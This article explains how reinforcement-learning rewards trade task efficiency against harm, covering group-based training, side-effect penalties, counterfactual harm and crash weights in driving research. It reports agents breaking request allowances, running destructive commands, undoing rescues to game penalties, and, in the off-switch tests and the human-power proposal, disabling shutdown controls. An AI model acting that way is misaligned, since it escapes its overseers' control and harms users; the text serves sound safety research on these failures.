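# Rewarding AI systems for protective actions alongside efficiency

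## Two rewards in one training signal

Rewarding AI systems for protective actions alongside efficiency means giving them credit during training for preventing harm as well as for finishing work quickly. The training method is reinforcement learning, in which a system acts, receives a numerical score, and learns to do more of what scored well. Developers often score a system on whether it completed a task, and some also deduct points for the time or computing it used. Harm affects the score only if developers include it in the scoring. The subject is relevant both to practical problems, such as software agents deleting the wrong files, and to computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's proposal that advanced AI should have something like "maternal instincts" towards people.

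A protective action is an action, or a decision not to act, that lowers the risk of harm to someone but usually hinders the task somewhat. The efficiency reward is the part of the training signal that rewards finishing the task and penalizes the use of time, steps or tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). The protective reward is the part that depends on harm, either as a bonus for precautions or a penalty for damage.

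### Policies, rewards and returns

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on training language models, uses a thermostat to introduce the basic parts of reinforcement learning. The state is the room's temperature, and the action is to turn the heater on or off. The reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The policy is the rule that chooses an action in each state. At first it turns the heater on and off roughly at random, but over many attempts it learns to heat the room when the room is cold. In a language model, the policy is the model itself, and a rollout is one complete attempt at a task.

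Training aims at the return, which adds up the rewards of a whole rollout:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks later rewards. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest average return over many rollouts. Discounting matters for protection because damage tends to come after the action that caused it. At γ = 0.99, a loss one hundred steps later counts at about 37% of its size. A loss discovered only after the rollout ends is left out of the return, whatever γ is.

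### Learning the reward from comparisons

Developers of language models base part of the reward on people's judgments because nobody has a formula for a good answer to, for example, someone panicking about a presentation. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts with a model that can already follow instructions. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from these choices to give any response a single score. The developer then trains the first model to produce responses that score well. OpenAI's InstructGPT, whose method became standard, used about 10,000 examples to teach the model to follow instructions, 33,000 prompts for the comparisons and 31,000 for the final training stage, according to Lambert.

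The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects the marks to the scores. It treats each choice as noisy evidence of a difference in underlying quality. If the reward model gives responses A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of one point raises a response's chance to 73%, and a lead of three raises it to 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. Only the differences between scores affect these probabilities, so adding 100 to every score would change nothing. This means no particular score marks the point at which a response becomes safe, which makes it harder to set a limit on harm.

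In the final stage, training maximises

average score − β × KL(policy, starting model)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. A large β keeps the two close together. Developers include this penalty because the reward model only approximates what people want, and heavy optimisation against it finds responses that score well without being good. The penalty also slows the loss of any careful habits the starting model had, though it protects bad habits just as well.

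RLHF in its usual form treats a whole response as one action and scores it once, so nothing remains to discount and γ is 1. The single score is a restriction too. As *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) points out, it can express only preferences that fit on one scale, with no cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. A person who compares a thorough but risky answer with a cautious, thinner one has to trade help against harm in their head, and only the verdict enters the data. (Safe RLHF, which fits one model to judgements of helpfulness and another to judgements of harm, is an attempt to keep the two apart.)

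RLHF is now one of several training stages. When a program can check the result, for example by running tests or comparing the answer with a known one, developers use that check as the reward. Much of the work on efficient agents builds on these rewards.

### What counts as efficiency

In this literature, an agent is a language model that works in a loop, calling a tool such as a web search or a command line, reading the result, and acting again until it finishes. An efficient agent must first complete the task, since a quick failure is of little use. But a reward for completion alone doesn't discourage extra steps, and agents take them. *CARE-PO* (Ye, Yao et al., 2026) examined 221 runs by two models on GAIA, a benchmark of long tasks that need tools, and found that 68% of the calls could be removed without breaking the chain of evidence behind the answer. Unnecessary calls add a lot of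 computation because each result stays in the model's context, and the model processes it again on every later turn.

The bluntest remedy is a hard cap on calls per rollout, which *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) describes as typical of agents whose reward depends on the final answer. Other designs favour short correct outputs over long ones. A charge on tool calls needs some idea of how many calls are reasonable. OTC-PO, which the survey *Toward Efficient Agents* (2026) cites as a way to cut redundant calls without losing accuracy, takes the fewest calls among the correct rollouts for the same task. As Ye and colleagues object, that standard moves with the policy; they fix a budget for each task before training instead. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) also uses a budget, with a penalty simple enough to write out:

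penalty = α × max(0, calls − B) / B

Here α sets the strength of the penalty and B is the budget, which is 1.5 times the number of calls in a reference solution, so a task with four reference calls allows six before any penalty applies. Training without this penalty lowered the model's aggregate score on three benchmarks by about nine points. Penalizing calls can therefore improve the work as well as save computing, so developers have good reason to keep doing it.

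Efficiency rewards can also discourage too many tool calls. In Ye and colleagues' comparison, a 27-billion-parameter model trained with a conventional efficiency reward drifted towards making none. It dropped some calls that were useful to the task, even though the completion reward encouraged them. *Learning When Not to Act* warns that strong penalties early in training can teach a policy to avoid tools before it has learned where they help.

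Precautions often lack even that support. Ye and colleagues judged each tool call by what it contributed to the answer, which is fair on a question-answering benchmark. But under that test, checking for a backup before deleting a file would count as a wasted call.

### Why training removes an unpaid precaution

Much current training uses an algorithm that compares rollouts in groups. *RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) describes how it samples several attempts at the same task and averages their rewards. It then makes the actions in an attempt more likely if that attempt's reward was above the average and less likely if it was below.

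Suppose eight attempts all finish the task, and four of them include a precaution that takes one extra step, with a penalty of 1. The careful attempts score half a point below the group average and the others half a point above it, so the update makes the precaution rarer. A careless attempt that did damage would still score half a point above the average, because the reward doesn't depend on damage. The next group contains fewer careful attempts, and its update makes the precaution rarer still.

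Reducing the penalty for an extra step may do little to protect a precaution, because many implementations divide each reward's gap from the group average by the spread of rewards in the group. When the extra step is the only thing that varies, a penalty of 0.01 then discourages it as strongly as a penalty of 1. With no penalty, all eight rewards are equal, so training neither discourages the precaution nor supports it. The reward does not count the harm a precaution prevents, but the precaution can still survive if it also makes the task more likely to succeed or if the call budget has room for it.

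Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) demonstrated the effect on a small grid in *AI Safety Gridworlds*. Their agent earned 50 points for reaching a goal and lost 1 for every step. To take the short route, the agent had to push a box into a place from which it could not move it back. On a longer route, it could still move the box back. A second score, which the agent never saw, deducted 5 or 10 points for leaving the box stuck. Both learning algorithms they tried produced agents that earned high reward and ignored what happened to the box.

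*Shortcuts and Boundaries* (Shen, 2026) provides the most direct evidence for language models because it also tested the same model before training. Shen gave a 4-billion-parameter model computing jobs that it could finish with local computation and requests to an external service, and the instructions stated how many requests it was allowed. Before training, the model broke the rules in 27.1% of 48 attempts. After training with a reward for verified output alone, it broke them in 75.0% of attempts. When the reward also included a deduction for any violation, the trained model broke them in 8.3%.

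The compliant version got less done. It scored 0.689 under the restricted allowance, against 0.908 for the version without the deduction, though part of that difference was work done with unauthorised requests. Overrunning an allowance is less serious than hurting someone, but the training pressure is of the same kind, because the reward omits a requirement that the instructions contain. Shen also built the tasks so that some violation always earned more than the best permitted run. The experiment shows what training does with such a conflict, but not how often ordinary training data contain one.

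Li and Shi measured something closer to real damage. They trained a model of the same size on TerminalBench, where it types commands into a live system, and counted destructive commands, such as wiping a directory or dropping a database, as violations. The model averaged 3.71 violations per attempt when it was rewarded only for the outcome, and 0.66 when training also penalised violations. This result deserves less confidence than Shen's because both versions solved only about a tenth of the tasks, and comparing two trained models cannot show that outcome training made either of them more destructive than it was at the start. A coding agent also ran the experiments and wrote the paper under the two researchers' direction.

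### The disk-space example

The remedies can be compared using one small example. A user asks an agent to free disk space. The agent earns 10 points for completing the task and loses 1 for each step. Before deleting anything, it can check for a backup, which takes one extra step. Without the check, 5% of deletions destroy the only copy of something. The check is always accurate, except where a later section changes that assumption, and its only drawback is the extra step. The numbers are made up for illustration.

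This reward does not depend on the lost copy, and developers can add it to training through a weight, a limit or a ranking. With a weight, training maximises the efficiency reward minus the weighted harm, so the weight sets how much efficiency reward offsets one unit of harm. With a limit, training maximises the efficiency reward while keeping average harm below a set level. With a ranking, also called strict priority, any reduction in harm outranks any gain in efficiency, so efficiency affects the choice only between policies that are equally safe.

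When an agent trained in one of these ways destroys the only copy of something, either the reward or the training may be at fault. The reward may set the wrong trade-off, so that the best-scoring policy skips the check, in which case the reward needs to change. Or the reward may favour checking but training failed to produce a policy that checks, in which case the training needs to change.

Leike and colleagues similarly distinguish specification problems, where the reward differs from what the designer wants, from robustness problems, where the reward is right but the agent still does badly. The stuck box is a specification problem. To test robustness, they trained agents to reach a goal without stepping into a lake of lava, using a reward that fully matched what the designer wanted, and then shifted the bridge across the lava by one cell. The agents behaved erratically, sometimes running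 straight at the lava, and their average returns were −72.5 and −78.5. Leike and colleagues still give specification the higher priority, because an agent earns more reward by becoming more robust but has no incentive to correct a faulty reward.

Learning can go wrong even when the surroundings don't change, though. Suppose the penalty for destroying an only copy is large enough that checking is clearly the better policy, and take a group of eight attempts again, four with the check and four without. There is about an 81% chance that none of the four unchecked deletions does damage, and the update then works against the check. In the remaining groups, the penalty pushes toward the check, and at its full size it would outweigh the updates from the other groups. But dividing by the spread limits its effect. No attempt in a group of eight can fall below the average by more than about 2.6 times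 the spread, however large the penalty, and with this mix of attempts the updates work against the check on balance at any penalty.

Penalising every unchecked deletion, whether or not a file is lost, avoids this failure because the penalty then appears in every mixed group. Li and Shi penalise actions in this way. They also add a few scripted demonstrations of the careful behaviour, since a reward can only reinforce what the policy sometimes does.

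## What counts as a protective action

Penalising unchecked deletions works in the disk-space example because someone has already decided that an unchecked deletion is dangerous. A protective reward for varied tasks needs a more general rule for recognising protective actions, which come in different kinds. Refraining means not doing the harmful thing, for example by leaving a file undeleted. A precaution is an extra step that makes the agent's own work safer, such as checking for a backup, asking the user or giving a warning. An intervention stops harm that someone or something else is causing, for example by halting another program that is wiping the disk.

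Refraining may be harmful, even though it looks like the safest of these actions. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, describe a doctor whose patient dies after the doctor fails to give a treatment that clinical guidelines require. On their account, the inaction was harmful because the doctor had a duty to treat.

A precaution protects people only if it can still change what happens. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, imagine a self-driving car that detects a stationary car ahead. The crash is eight seconds away, and the designers assume that the driver, Bob, needs ten seconds to react to an alert, so the car steers into the safety fence without alerting him. Bob is injured, though less badly than he would have been in the collision. If the designers are right about his reactions, an alert would have been useless. But Bob claims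 he could have swerved around the stationary car unhurt, in which case alerting him would have been the protective action.

A grid test in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) presents a hard case for intervention. A pallet moves towards a person, and the agent can block it. Turner and colleagues score blocking as a failure because they want agents not to interfere with what is already under way. That is fair if the person is waiting for a delivery. But if the pallet is about to hit them, an agent still gets a perfect score for standing by. Nothing on the grid distinguishes the two situations.

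Rewarding one kind of protection does not necessarily produce the others. Suppose developers deduct 100 points whenever the disk-space agent destroys the only copy of a file. Skipping the check now loses 5 points on average, while the extra step loses 1, so the best policy is to check and leave files without a backup alone. But if another program is wiping the user's files, stopping it takes the agent a step and earns no points, so training would remove this intervention just as it removed the check when it was unrewarded.

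Giving the agent 2 points for each check instead would lead it to check for a backup, but if it found none, it would still earn 10 points by deleting the file. A bonus for stopping other people's deletions would leave the agent's own deletions unpenalised, and could even reward it for creating dangers and then removing them. Developers could cover all deletions by penalising each lost file, whoever deleted it, but the agent would then also gain by stopping a user from deleting her own old drafts.

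### Choosing a baseline

To avoid this, the reward has to separate losses that the agent caused or should have prevented from changes it isn't responsible for. This requires a baseline to compare the outcome against. Richens and colleagues liken the question "was this harmful?" to "was this treatment effective?", which nobody can answer without knowing whether the alternative was another drug or no drug.

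Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, studied penalties of this form:

total reward = task reward − β × d(current state, baseline state)

Here d measures how far the current state has moved from the baseline, and β is the weight on that distance. The designer doesn't have to list forbidden effects. With a suitable β, an agent crossing a room will walk around a vase because the detour takes little extra effort, but an agent making an omelette will still break eggs because the task is impossible otherwise.

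The obvious baseline is the starting state, the world as it was when the agent began. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a small simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry person who will eat it. The agent earned 50 points for reaching a goal square, and touching the sushi did not change the length of its route. On a scale where 1 is the desired behaviour, an agent with no penalty scored 0.8, since it usually left the dish alone. With a starting-state baseline and either of the two main distance measures, the score fell to 0. Nobody can restore an eaten dish, so the agent reduced its penalty by taking the sushi off the belt, which Krakovna and colleagues call interference.

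The inaction baseline avoids interference by comparing the world with what it would have been if the agent had done nothing from the start. The person eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to prevent it. But this baseline fails when the task is a rescue. In another test, the belt carried a vase that would break when it reached the end, and the agent earned 50 points for taking it off. The vase breaks in the comparison world, so after the rescue the agent incurs a penalty at every step while the vase stays whole. Many versions of the penalty led the agent to collect its 50 points and then put the vase back on the belt, which is known as offsetting. Agents that did this scored 0, while an agent with no penalty scored 0.98.

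A stepwise inaction baseline, which Krakovna and colleagues adapted from Turner and colleagues, is the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing for just the latest step. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it safe, so the agent is penalized for the rescue at most once and gains nothing by undoing it. Every distance measure that Krakovna and colleagues tried with this baseline passed both tests.

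Comparing each action with doing nothing at that step can miss delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it breaks, the breakage is part of the baseline. The remedy is to simulate a period of inaction from both states, with and without the latest action, and compare the results. A harder problem arises when doing nothing is itself dangerous. If an agent is driving on a winding road, inaction at any moment leads to a crash, so the agent is not penalized for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. Krakovna and colleagues suggest comparing with a car that simply follows the road, but acknowledge that such a default is hard to define in general.

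The stepwise baseline also does not reward interventions. Doing nothing always has a penalty of zero, even when a vase is about to break. The agent in the vase test acted only because rescuing the vase was its task.

### Measuring the change

A penalty also requires a measure of distance from the baseline. The simplest is how hard it would be to get back. Let R(x; y) be the reachability of state y from state x, which is 1 if the agent is already there, 0 if it can never get there, and in between if getting there takes time. The penalty could then be 1 − R(current; baseline). But any irreversible action incurs the full penalty of 1, so breaking a hundred vases incurs the same penalty as breaking one. In the stuck-box grid from *AI Safety Gridworlds*, the agent can never restore the exact starting position, whichever way it pushes the box. Agents with this penalty therefore had no reason to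 avoid pushing the box into the corner, and they scored 0.

Relative reachability, the measure that Krakovna and colleagues propose, looks at every state the agent might want to reach:

d = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0)

The sum runs over all states s, and |S| is the number of states, so the result is the average loss of reachability compared with the baseline. Pushing the box into the corner rules out every state in which the box is somewhere else, so it reduces reachability more than pushing the box to a place where the agent can still move it. Agents with this measure took the safer route and scored close to 1.

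Attainable utility preservation (AUP), from Turner and colleagues, replaces states with goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. For each one, Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward of that type the agent could still collect after taking action a in state s. The training reward is then

penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|

reward(s, a) = task reward − λ × penalty(s, a) / Σ Qᵢ(s, nothing)

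The division expresses the penalty as a share of everything the agent could have achieved by doing nothing. Random goals are useful because serious damage affects many goals at once, including ones the designer never listed. Turner and colleagues used 30 random functions by default and found that five were enough. They also showed how too much caution stops the agent from working. Reaching the goal ends the attempt and reduces every auxiliary value to zero, so the penalty equals λ. With a task reward of 1, the agent's net reward is 0.33 at their default λ of 0.67, and it never finishes if λ is above 1.

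"Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation" compares its method, AUP, with altered versions of AUP, the original form of relative reachability and an ordinary agent. The agent had to avoid a different action in each of five tests: wedging a crate in a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off switch, putting a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt and blocking a pallet.

| Method | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
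|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP with stepwise baseline | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| AUP with starting-state baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| AUP with inaction baseline | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| AUP penalising only decreases | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |

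The off-switch results show why AUP penalises any change in what the agent can achieve, rather than losses alone. An agent that avoids shutdown can achieve more than one that accepts it, so a penalty on losses never discourages disabling the switch. But as Krakovna and colleagues note, penalising gains can also hold an agent back from making improvements that people want.

These results are encouraging for penalty design, but they come from tiny grids, and the successful AUP agent had a perfect model of its surroundings. A version that learned without a model failed the off-switch test because it missed most of the delayed effect. With that experiment's discount factor, its penalty for disabling the switch was 1 unit before scaling, whereas a comparison with actual shutdown would have made it 250. Krakovna and colleagues also chose β by looking at the hidden score, which a real-world designer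 would not have. Their measure needs the reachability between every pair of states, which they say is not feasible to compute beyond simple grids.

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) extended AUP to large, randomly generated worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, a simulation in which patterns of cells grow and die. Using a single random auxiliary reward, the agent completed its tasks and avoided many side effects with modest overhead. More recently, *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extended the method to arbitrary scoring functions and adjusted λ during operation to limit the long-run rate of bad outcomes.

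A more basic limitation for protecting people is that these measures count lost options regardless of who minds losing them. Relative reachability could give the same penalty to publishing someone's medical record and adding a line to a permanent log, because both are irreversible. Krakovna and colleagues suggest using human feedback to learn which states matter more. The penalty would then depend on what people value, which is also the starting point for definitions of harm.

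### Harm as a comparison with what would have happened

Richens and colleagues start from the leading philosophical definition, the counterfactual comparative account. It holds that an action harms a person if they would have been better off without it. They replace "without it" with a default action chosen for the case, such as giving a placebo. If the person cares only about the outcome, the harm done by action a that led to outcome y is

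h(a, y) = Σ P(y\* under the default, given a and y) × max(0, U(y\*) − U(y))

The sum is over the outcomes y\* that the default action might have produced, and U measures how good an outcome is for the person. The maximum with zero stops cases where the action helped from cancelling out cases where it hurt.

Their main example involves a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Both leave 80% of patients alive, so an agent that scores only survival is indifferent between them. But half of the patients killed by treatment 2 would have recovered untreated, so its expected harm is 0.1, while treatment 1 harms nobody. Treatment 2 makes up for this by saving more of the patients who would have died, 40% of all patients against 30%. To make an agent prefer treatment 1, Richens and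 colleagues subtract the harm a second time, with a weight:

V = U − λh

The paper then proves that objectives that depend only on the situation, the action and the actual outcome cannot reliably rule out strictly harmful actions. An action is strictly harmful if some other action does less harm and is at least as good for the person on average. For any such objective, some change in how actions lead to outcomes can make a strictly harmful action the one that maximises it, provided the person's welfare depends on outcomes to some degree. This holds even if the agent retrains under the new conditions. Maximising V never leads to a strictly harmful action when λ is above zero, because an action with less harm and no less utility would score higher.

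The theorem covers ordinary reward models, so it applies to reinforcement learning from human feedback. If people gave low ratings to deaths after treatment 2, the agent would learn to avoid that treatment, but what it learned would depend on how the treatments behaved during training. However, the theorem shows only that a harmful change exists, not that such a change is likely or that the extra harm would be large.

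Richens and colleagues give an example in which ordinary caution goes wrong. Alice has invested $80 and expects a return of $100, give or take $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a trade that adds a guaranteed $10, or cancel the investment and return her $80. An assistant that maximises her expected return multiplies the investment by 20, so a loss of $100 becomes a loss of $2,000. One that penalises variance never takes the guaranteed $10, and with a large enough penalty it shrinks or cancels the investment. It treats the market's swings as if it had caused them. An assistant that penalises counterfactual harm never lowers her expected return.

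They also applied the measure to a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, fitted to data from clinical trials. With λ at 100, the best dose fell from 19.3 to 17.3 mg a day. Lowering the dose enough to cut expected harm by 90% reduced the treatment effect by only 2%.

The calculation needs a causal model, because no trial can show what would have happened to the same patient without the drug. Even with incomplete knowledge, one can sometimes calculate an upper limit on the harm. The disk-space example is easier, since a file the agent had left alone would normally still be there.

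### When either cause would have been enough

The word "normally" obscures the best-known objection to the counterfactual account, which comes from cases philosophers call preemption. If an agent deletes a folder at noon that a scheduled job would have wiped an hour later, the user is no worse off by evening than if the agent had done nothing, so the account treats the deletion as harmless. Beckers and colleagues give the example of a military drone that bombs a refugee camp that rebels were about to destroy.

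Richens and colleagues reply by separating total harm from direct harm. Total harm covers every effect of the agent's action, including that the scheduled job found nothing left to delete. Direct harm leaves that effect out, so the comparison is with a world in which neither the agent nor the job deletes the folder, and the deletion counts as harmful.

Beckers and colleagues prefer to change the definition. On their account, an action harms someone if the person ends up below a default level of welfare and the action was an actual cause of this outcome rather than a better one. To test for an actual cause, one changes the action while holding some other facts as they were. The scheduled job did not in fact wipe the folder. If one holds that fixed and removes the agent's deletion, the folder survives, so the agent caused the loss. Beckers and colleagues object that Richens and colleagues give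 no principle for choosing which effects to leave out, so a modeller can tailor the answer.

Richens and colleagues respond with pairs of cases that have the same causal structure but seem to call for different verdicts. In the first case of one pair, Alice steals $1 from Bob, which prevents a thief from taking $2. In the second, Alice shoots a captive she cannot rescue, to spare him death by torture. Many people would say she harmed Bob but not the captive, and no single formula applied to the causal structure can give both verdicts.

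They also argue that the rival definition finds harm where there is none. A soldier is drowning while two enemy sharpshooters watch. One will shoot him if his officer attempts a rescue, and the other will shoot him if the officer does not. The officer stays on the bank, and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier. If one holds fixed that the first sharpshooter never fired, a rescue would have saved the soldier. The rival definition therefore counts the officer as having harmed him, although he would have died either way.

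The other main dispute is whether failing to benefit someone counts as harm. If Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs and decides to keep them, Robin is worse off than he might have been, but few people would call that harm. Both definitions can avoid calling it harm by setting the default so that Robin gets no clubs. If he has a claim to the clubs, they can instead set the default so that he gets them, and keeping them then counts as harm. Beckers and colleagues give the example of withholding a tip, which harms a waiter in the United States, who depends on tips, but not a waiter in a country where nobody expects them.

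They argue that a default level of welfare works better than a default action for measuring harm. If a doctor follows the guidelines and prescribes a drug that causes a rare, severe allergic reaction, the doctor has clearly harmed the patient. But if following the guidelines is the default action, the measured harm is zero. Richens and colleagues reply that the question is about the drug's effect, so the right default is no treatment.

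I find neither definition ready to serve as a training signal by itself.

Someone has to choose the default for each kind of task before training begins. The approach of Richens and colleagues also requires choosing which effects to leave out. The definition from Beckers and colleagues gives only a yes or no; their companion paper, *Quantifying Harm* (2022), covers amounts of harm. Developers can still learn from the debate how to reward interventions. If the default is that the agent stops another program from wiping the disk, standing by counts as harm and incurs the penalty. The default therefore has to reflect what the agent owes the people around it.

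### Preserving people's power to choose

Beckers and colleagues quote the philosopher Bradley, who called harm a "Frankensteinian jumble" and wanted to replace it with better-behaved notions. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose an objective that does without a definition of harm. Their agent gets no reward for a task. It earns reward when people are able to reach many different goals, whatever those goals happen to be. A person's power is

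W = log₂ Σ V(g)^ζ

where V(g) is the probability that the person could reach goal g if they tried, allowing for their mistakes and for how other people behave. Someone who can choose among eight goals and be certain of reaching any of them has 3 bits of power. Setting ζ above 1 favours reliable options over gambles.

To combine people, write X for the sum inside the logarithm. The agent's reward at each moment is

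U = −(Σ X^−ξ)^η

where the sum runs over people. With ξ at 1, taking away one person's last choice between two options costs more than the agent could ever gain by giving more power to someone who already has such a choice. An η above 1 discourages sacrificing everyone's power now for more power later, or the reverse.

In principle, this objective rewards all three kinds of protection. Destroying things people could use reduces those people's power, so the agent has reason not to do it, and to intervene when someone else is about to disable or trap a person. It also has reason to ask before acting, because people give mistaken orders. In one of Heitzig and Potham's simplified models, where people err 10% of the time, the agent asks for confirmation twice and then obeys. It must obey eventually, because otherwise the person would not have a choice. If a user really wants her only copy deleted,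 the agent would therefore delete it after some delay.

The experimental evidence is slight. In a small grid, a locked door blocked a person from part of the space. The robot did not know where the person wanted to go, but in all five training runs it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way.

A person who freely chooses a risk is a harder test. Heitzig and Potham conclude that their agent would give someone the means to harm themselves only if it judged them sufficiently rational and very unlikely to come to harm. Suppose a climber asks for equipment for a dangerous route. Without it, she can be certain of reaching any of 8 goals. With it, she can be certain of reaching any of 16 if she stays safe, but only 2 if she has an accident. If ξ and η are both 1 and only her life after the climb counts, the agent's reward is −1/8 without the equipment, −1/16 with it if she stays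 safe, and −1/2 after an accident. The agent therefore hands over the equipment only if the chance of an accident is below one in seven.

This calculation ignores how much she wants to climb. The agent is designed not to form beliefs about people's actual goals, so it treats someone who has trained for years the same as someone acting on a whim, unless it estimates that one of them is more likely to make a mistake. This protects people from an agent that guesses their wishes wrongly, but it also gives little weight to informed consent.

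Counterfactual harm treats the climber differently because it uses her own view of what is good for her. If the agent stops a climb that would have gone well, it has harmed her compared with leaving her alone. But if it hands over the equipment and she falls, that also counts as harm, even though she accepted the risk. A large λ would therefore push the agent towards refusing to hand it over. With a starting-state baseline, the agent might try to stop her for the same reason that it took away the sushi.

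Heitzig and Potham's agent can also override people's control over it. Given control over its own pause and destroy buttons, it would usually disable the destroy button and leave the pause button working, because its destruction would permanently deprive people of its help. If it thought itself very helpful, it might disable the pause button too. Heitzig and Potham are unsure whether to call this undesirable, since the agent would do it only when that increased human power overall. That defence depends on the agent being right about its own usefulness, and they warn that faulty training could give it a convenient but inaccurate model of the world.

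## Putting a price on harm

Whichever measure of harm developers choose, they still have to decide how much efficiency an agent should give up to avoid it. The usual method is a weighted sum, in which training maximises

total reward = efficiency reward − w × harm

The weight w sets how many points of task reward offset one unit of harm. With a weight of 50 on lost files, a shortcut that loses one file raises the total reward if it earns more than 50 points and lowers it if it earns less. The side-effect penalties and the counterfactual-harm objective in the previous section have the same form, with β or λ as the weight.

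### The threshold in the disk-space example

In the disk-space example, the check costs 1 point and removes a 5% risk of destroying an only copy. If each lost copy incurs a penalty P, skipping the check loses 0.05 × P on average, so checking pays only if

0.05 × P > 1

which means that P must be above 20. At a penalty of 19 the best policy never checks, and at 21 it always does. In general, the penalty has to exceed the cost of the precaution divided by the probability of harm without it, so the threshold moves when either of them changes.

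| Risk without the check | Cost of a step | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 20 |
| 0.5% | 1 | 200 |
| 5% | 5 | 100 |
| 0.5% | 5 | 1,000 |

Suppose a developer tries several penalties for a lost file in a test environment where the risk is 5%, and settles on 50 points because the agent then checks. On a computer where the risk is 0.5%, skipping the check loses only 0.25 points on average, so the same penalty favours skipping it. The agent would also stop checking if the developer raised the penalty for each step from 1 point to 5 to save computing, because a lost file would then count as much as 10 steps instead of 50.

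Whether these are failures depends on why the developer chose 50. If a file is worth 50 steps, the agent is right to skip the check at a risk of 0.5%, because checking would take 200 steps for every file saved. But if the developer chose 50 only because it made the agent check in the test environment, there is no reason to expect that number to work elsewhere. The higher step charge is a mistake in both cases, unless computing has become five times as expensive.

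### Kilometres per crash

Research on self-driving cars is a well-documented example of developers choosing weights because they seemed to work. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 publications that used reinforcement learning for driving. They studied ten closely and wrote to the researchers for details missing from the papers. For eight papers, the researchers explained that they had designed the reward by starting with a sum of several terms, then adjusting the terms or their weights until the trained agent drove well enough.

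To find how heavily each reward penalizes a crash, Knox and colleagues compared the scores of a drive that reaches its destination, a drive that crashes halfway, and a car that stays parked. They could estimate all three scores for nine of the ten papers. In the tenth, a collision appeared to be impossible. Staying parked should score higher than crashing, but in seven of the nine rewards the crash scored higher.

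One of the seven rewards was published with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. The car earned a point for every metre of progress and lost 0.00002 points for total collision damage. For a one-kilometre trip, Knox and colleagues put the successful drive at 1,003 points, the crash at 501 and staying parked at 0. Another reward came from a racing video game, which they said should not be held to the standards of real roads.

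For the other two rewards, they calculated an indifference point. This is the success rate p at which driving scores the same on average as staying parked:

score(parked) = p × score(success) + (1 − p) × score(crash)

One of these rewards was for crossing an intersection. The car lost 0.01 points every fifth of a second and 10 points for a collision, and gained 1 point for reaching the other side. A successful crossing in four seconds scores 0.8, a crash halfway scores −10.1, and waiting until the 20-second time limit scores −1. Solving the equation gives p = 0.835, or about five successful crossings for each crash. Since a crossing is about 20 metres long, the car scores more on average by driving than by waiting unless it crashes more often than about once every 110 metres.

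Knox and colleagues compared these figures with the rates of police-reported crashes among American drivers. As a very low standard, they estimated how often drunk 16- and 17-year-olds crash by multiplying the crash risk for that age group by 37. None of the nine rewards required safer driving than that. The strictest tolerated about one crash per kilometre, 2,000 times the estimated rate for the drunk teenagers. In the first version of the paper, they put this multiple at 4,666.

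The exact numbers depend on assumptions about the length of each trip and the car's speed. The calculation also leaves out discounting, though nearly all the papers used it in training. But even large errors would probably not close a 2,000-fold gap. The results describe research prototypes from 2020 or earlier, so they don't show how companies weigh crashes in the cars now on the road.

Keeping collision penalties low during training can help an agent learn to drive. An untrained agent crashes often, so with a realistic penalty its best option may be to stay parked, and then it never learns. Knox and colleagues reply that developers can start with a more competent policy, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves. Otherwise, the low penalty would remain in the reward after the agent had become good enough to drive under a stricter one.

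Later work has not settled the problem. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, found that most of the driving rewards they reviewed simply added the terms, which gave safety no priority over progress. Others used weights, often tuned by hand, although the best weights can vary with the manoeuvre and the surroundings. The only method they found for validating a reward was the set of checks by Knox and colleagues, one of which they considered impractical to do by hand for something as complex as driving. They did not repeat the crash calculation.

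Abouelazm and colleagues also discuss a car blocked by an obstacle. If the car loses points for every moment without progress, waiting can eventually lose it more points than crashing. The intersection reward deducts 0.05 points for each second of waiting, so waiting 200 seconds would lose as many points as a collision. The 20-second limit ended each attempt long before that, but a developer who reused the same reward without the limit would create this problem.

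Other rewards price harm in more detail. A flat penalty makes a scrape at walking pace as bad as hitting a pedestrian at high speed, so some researchers use a collision penalty that grows with speed v:

penalty = x × (v² + 0.5)

This does not guarantee an adequate price. The reward that tolerated a crash per kilometre already used this formula, with x set to 1,000.

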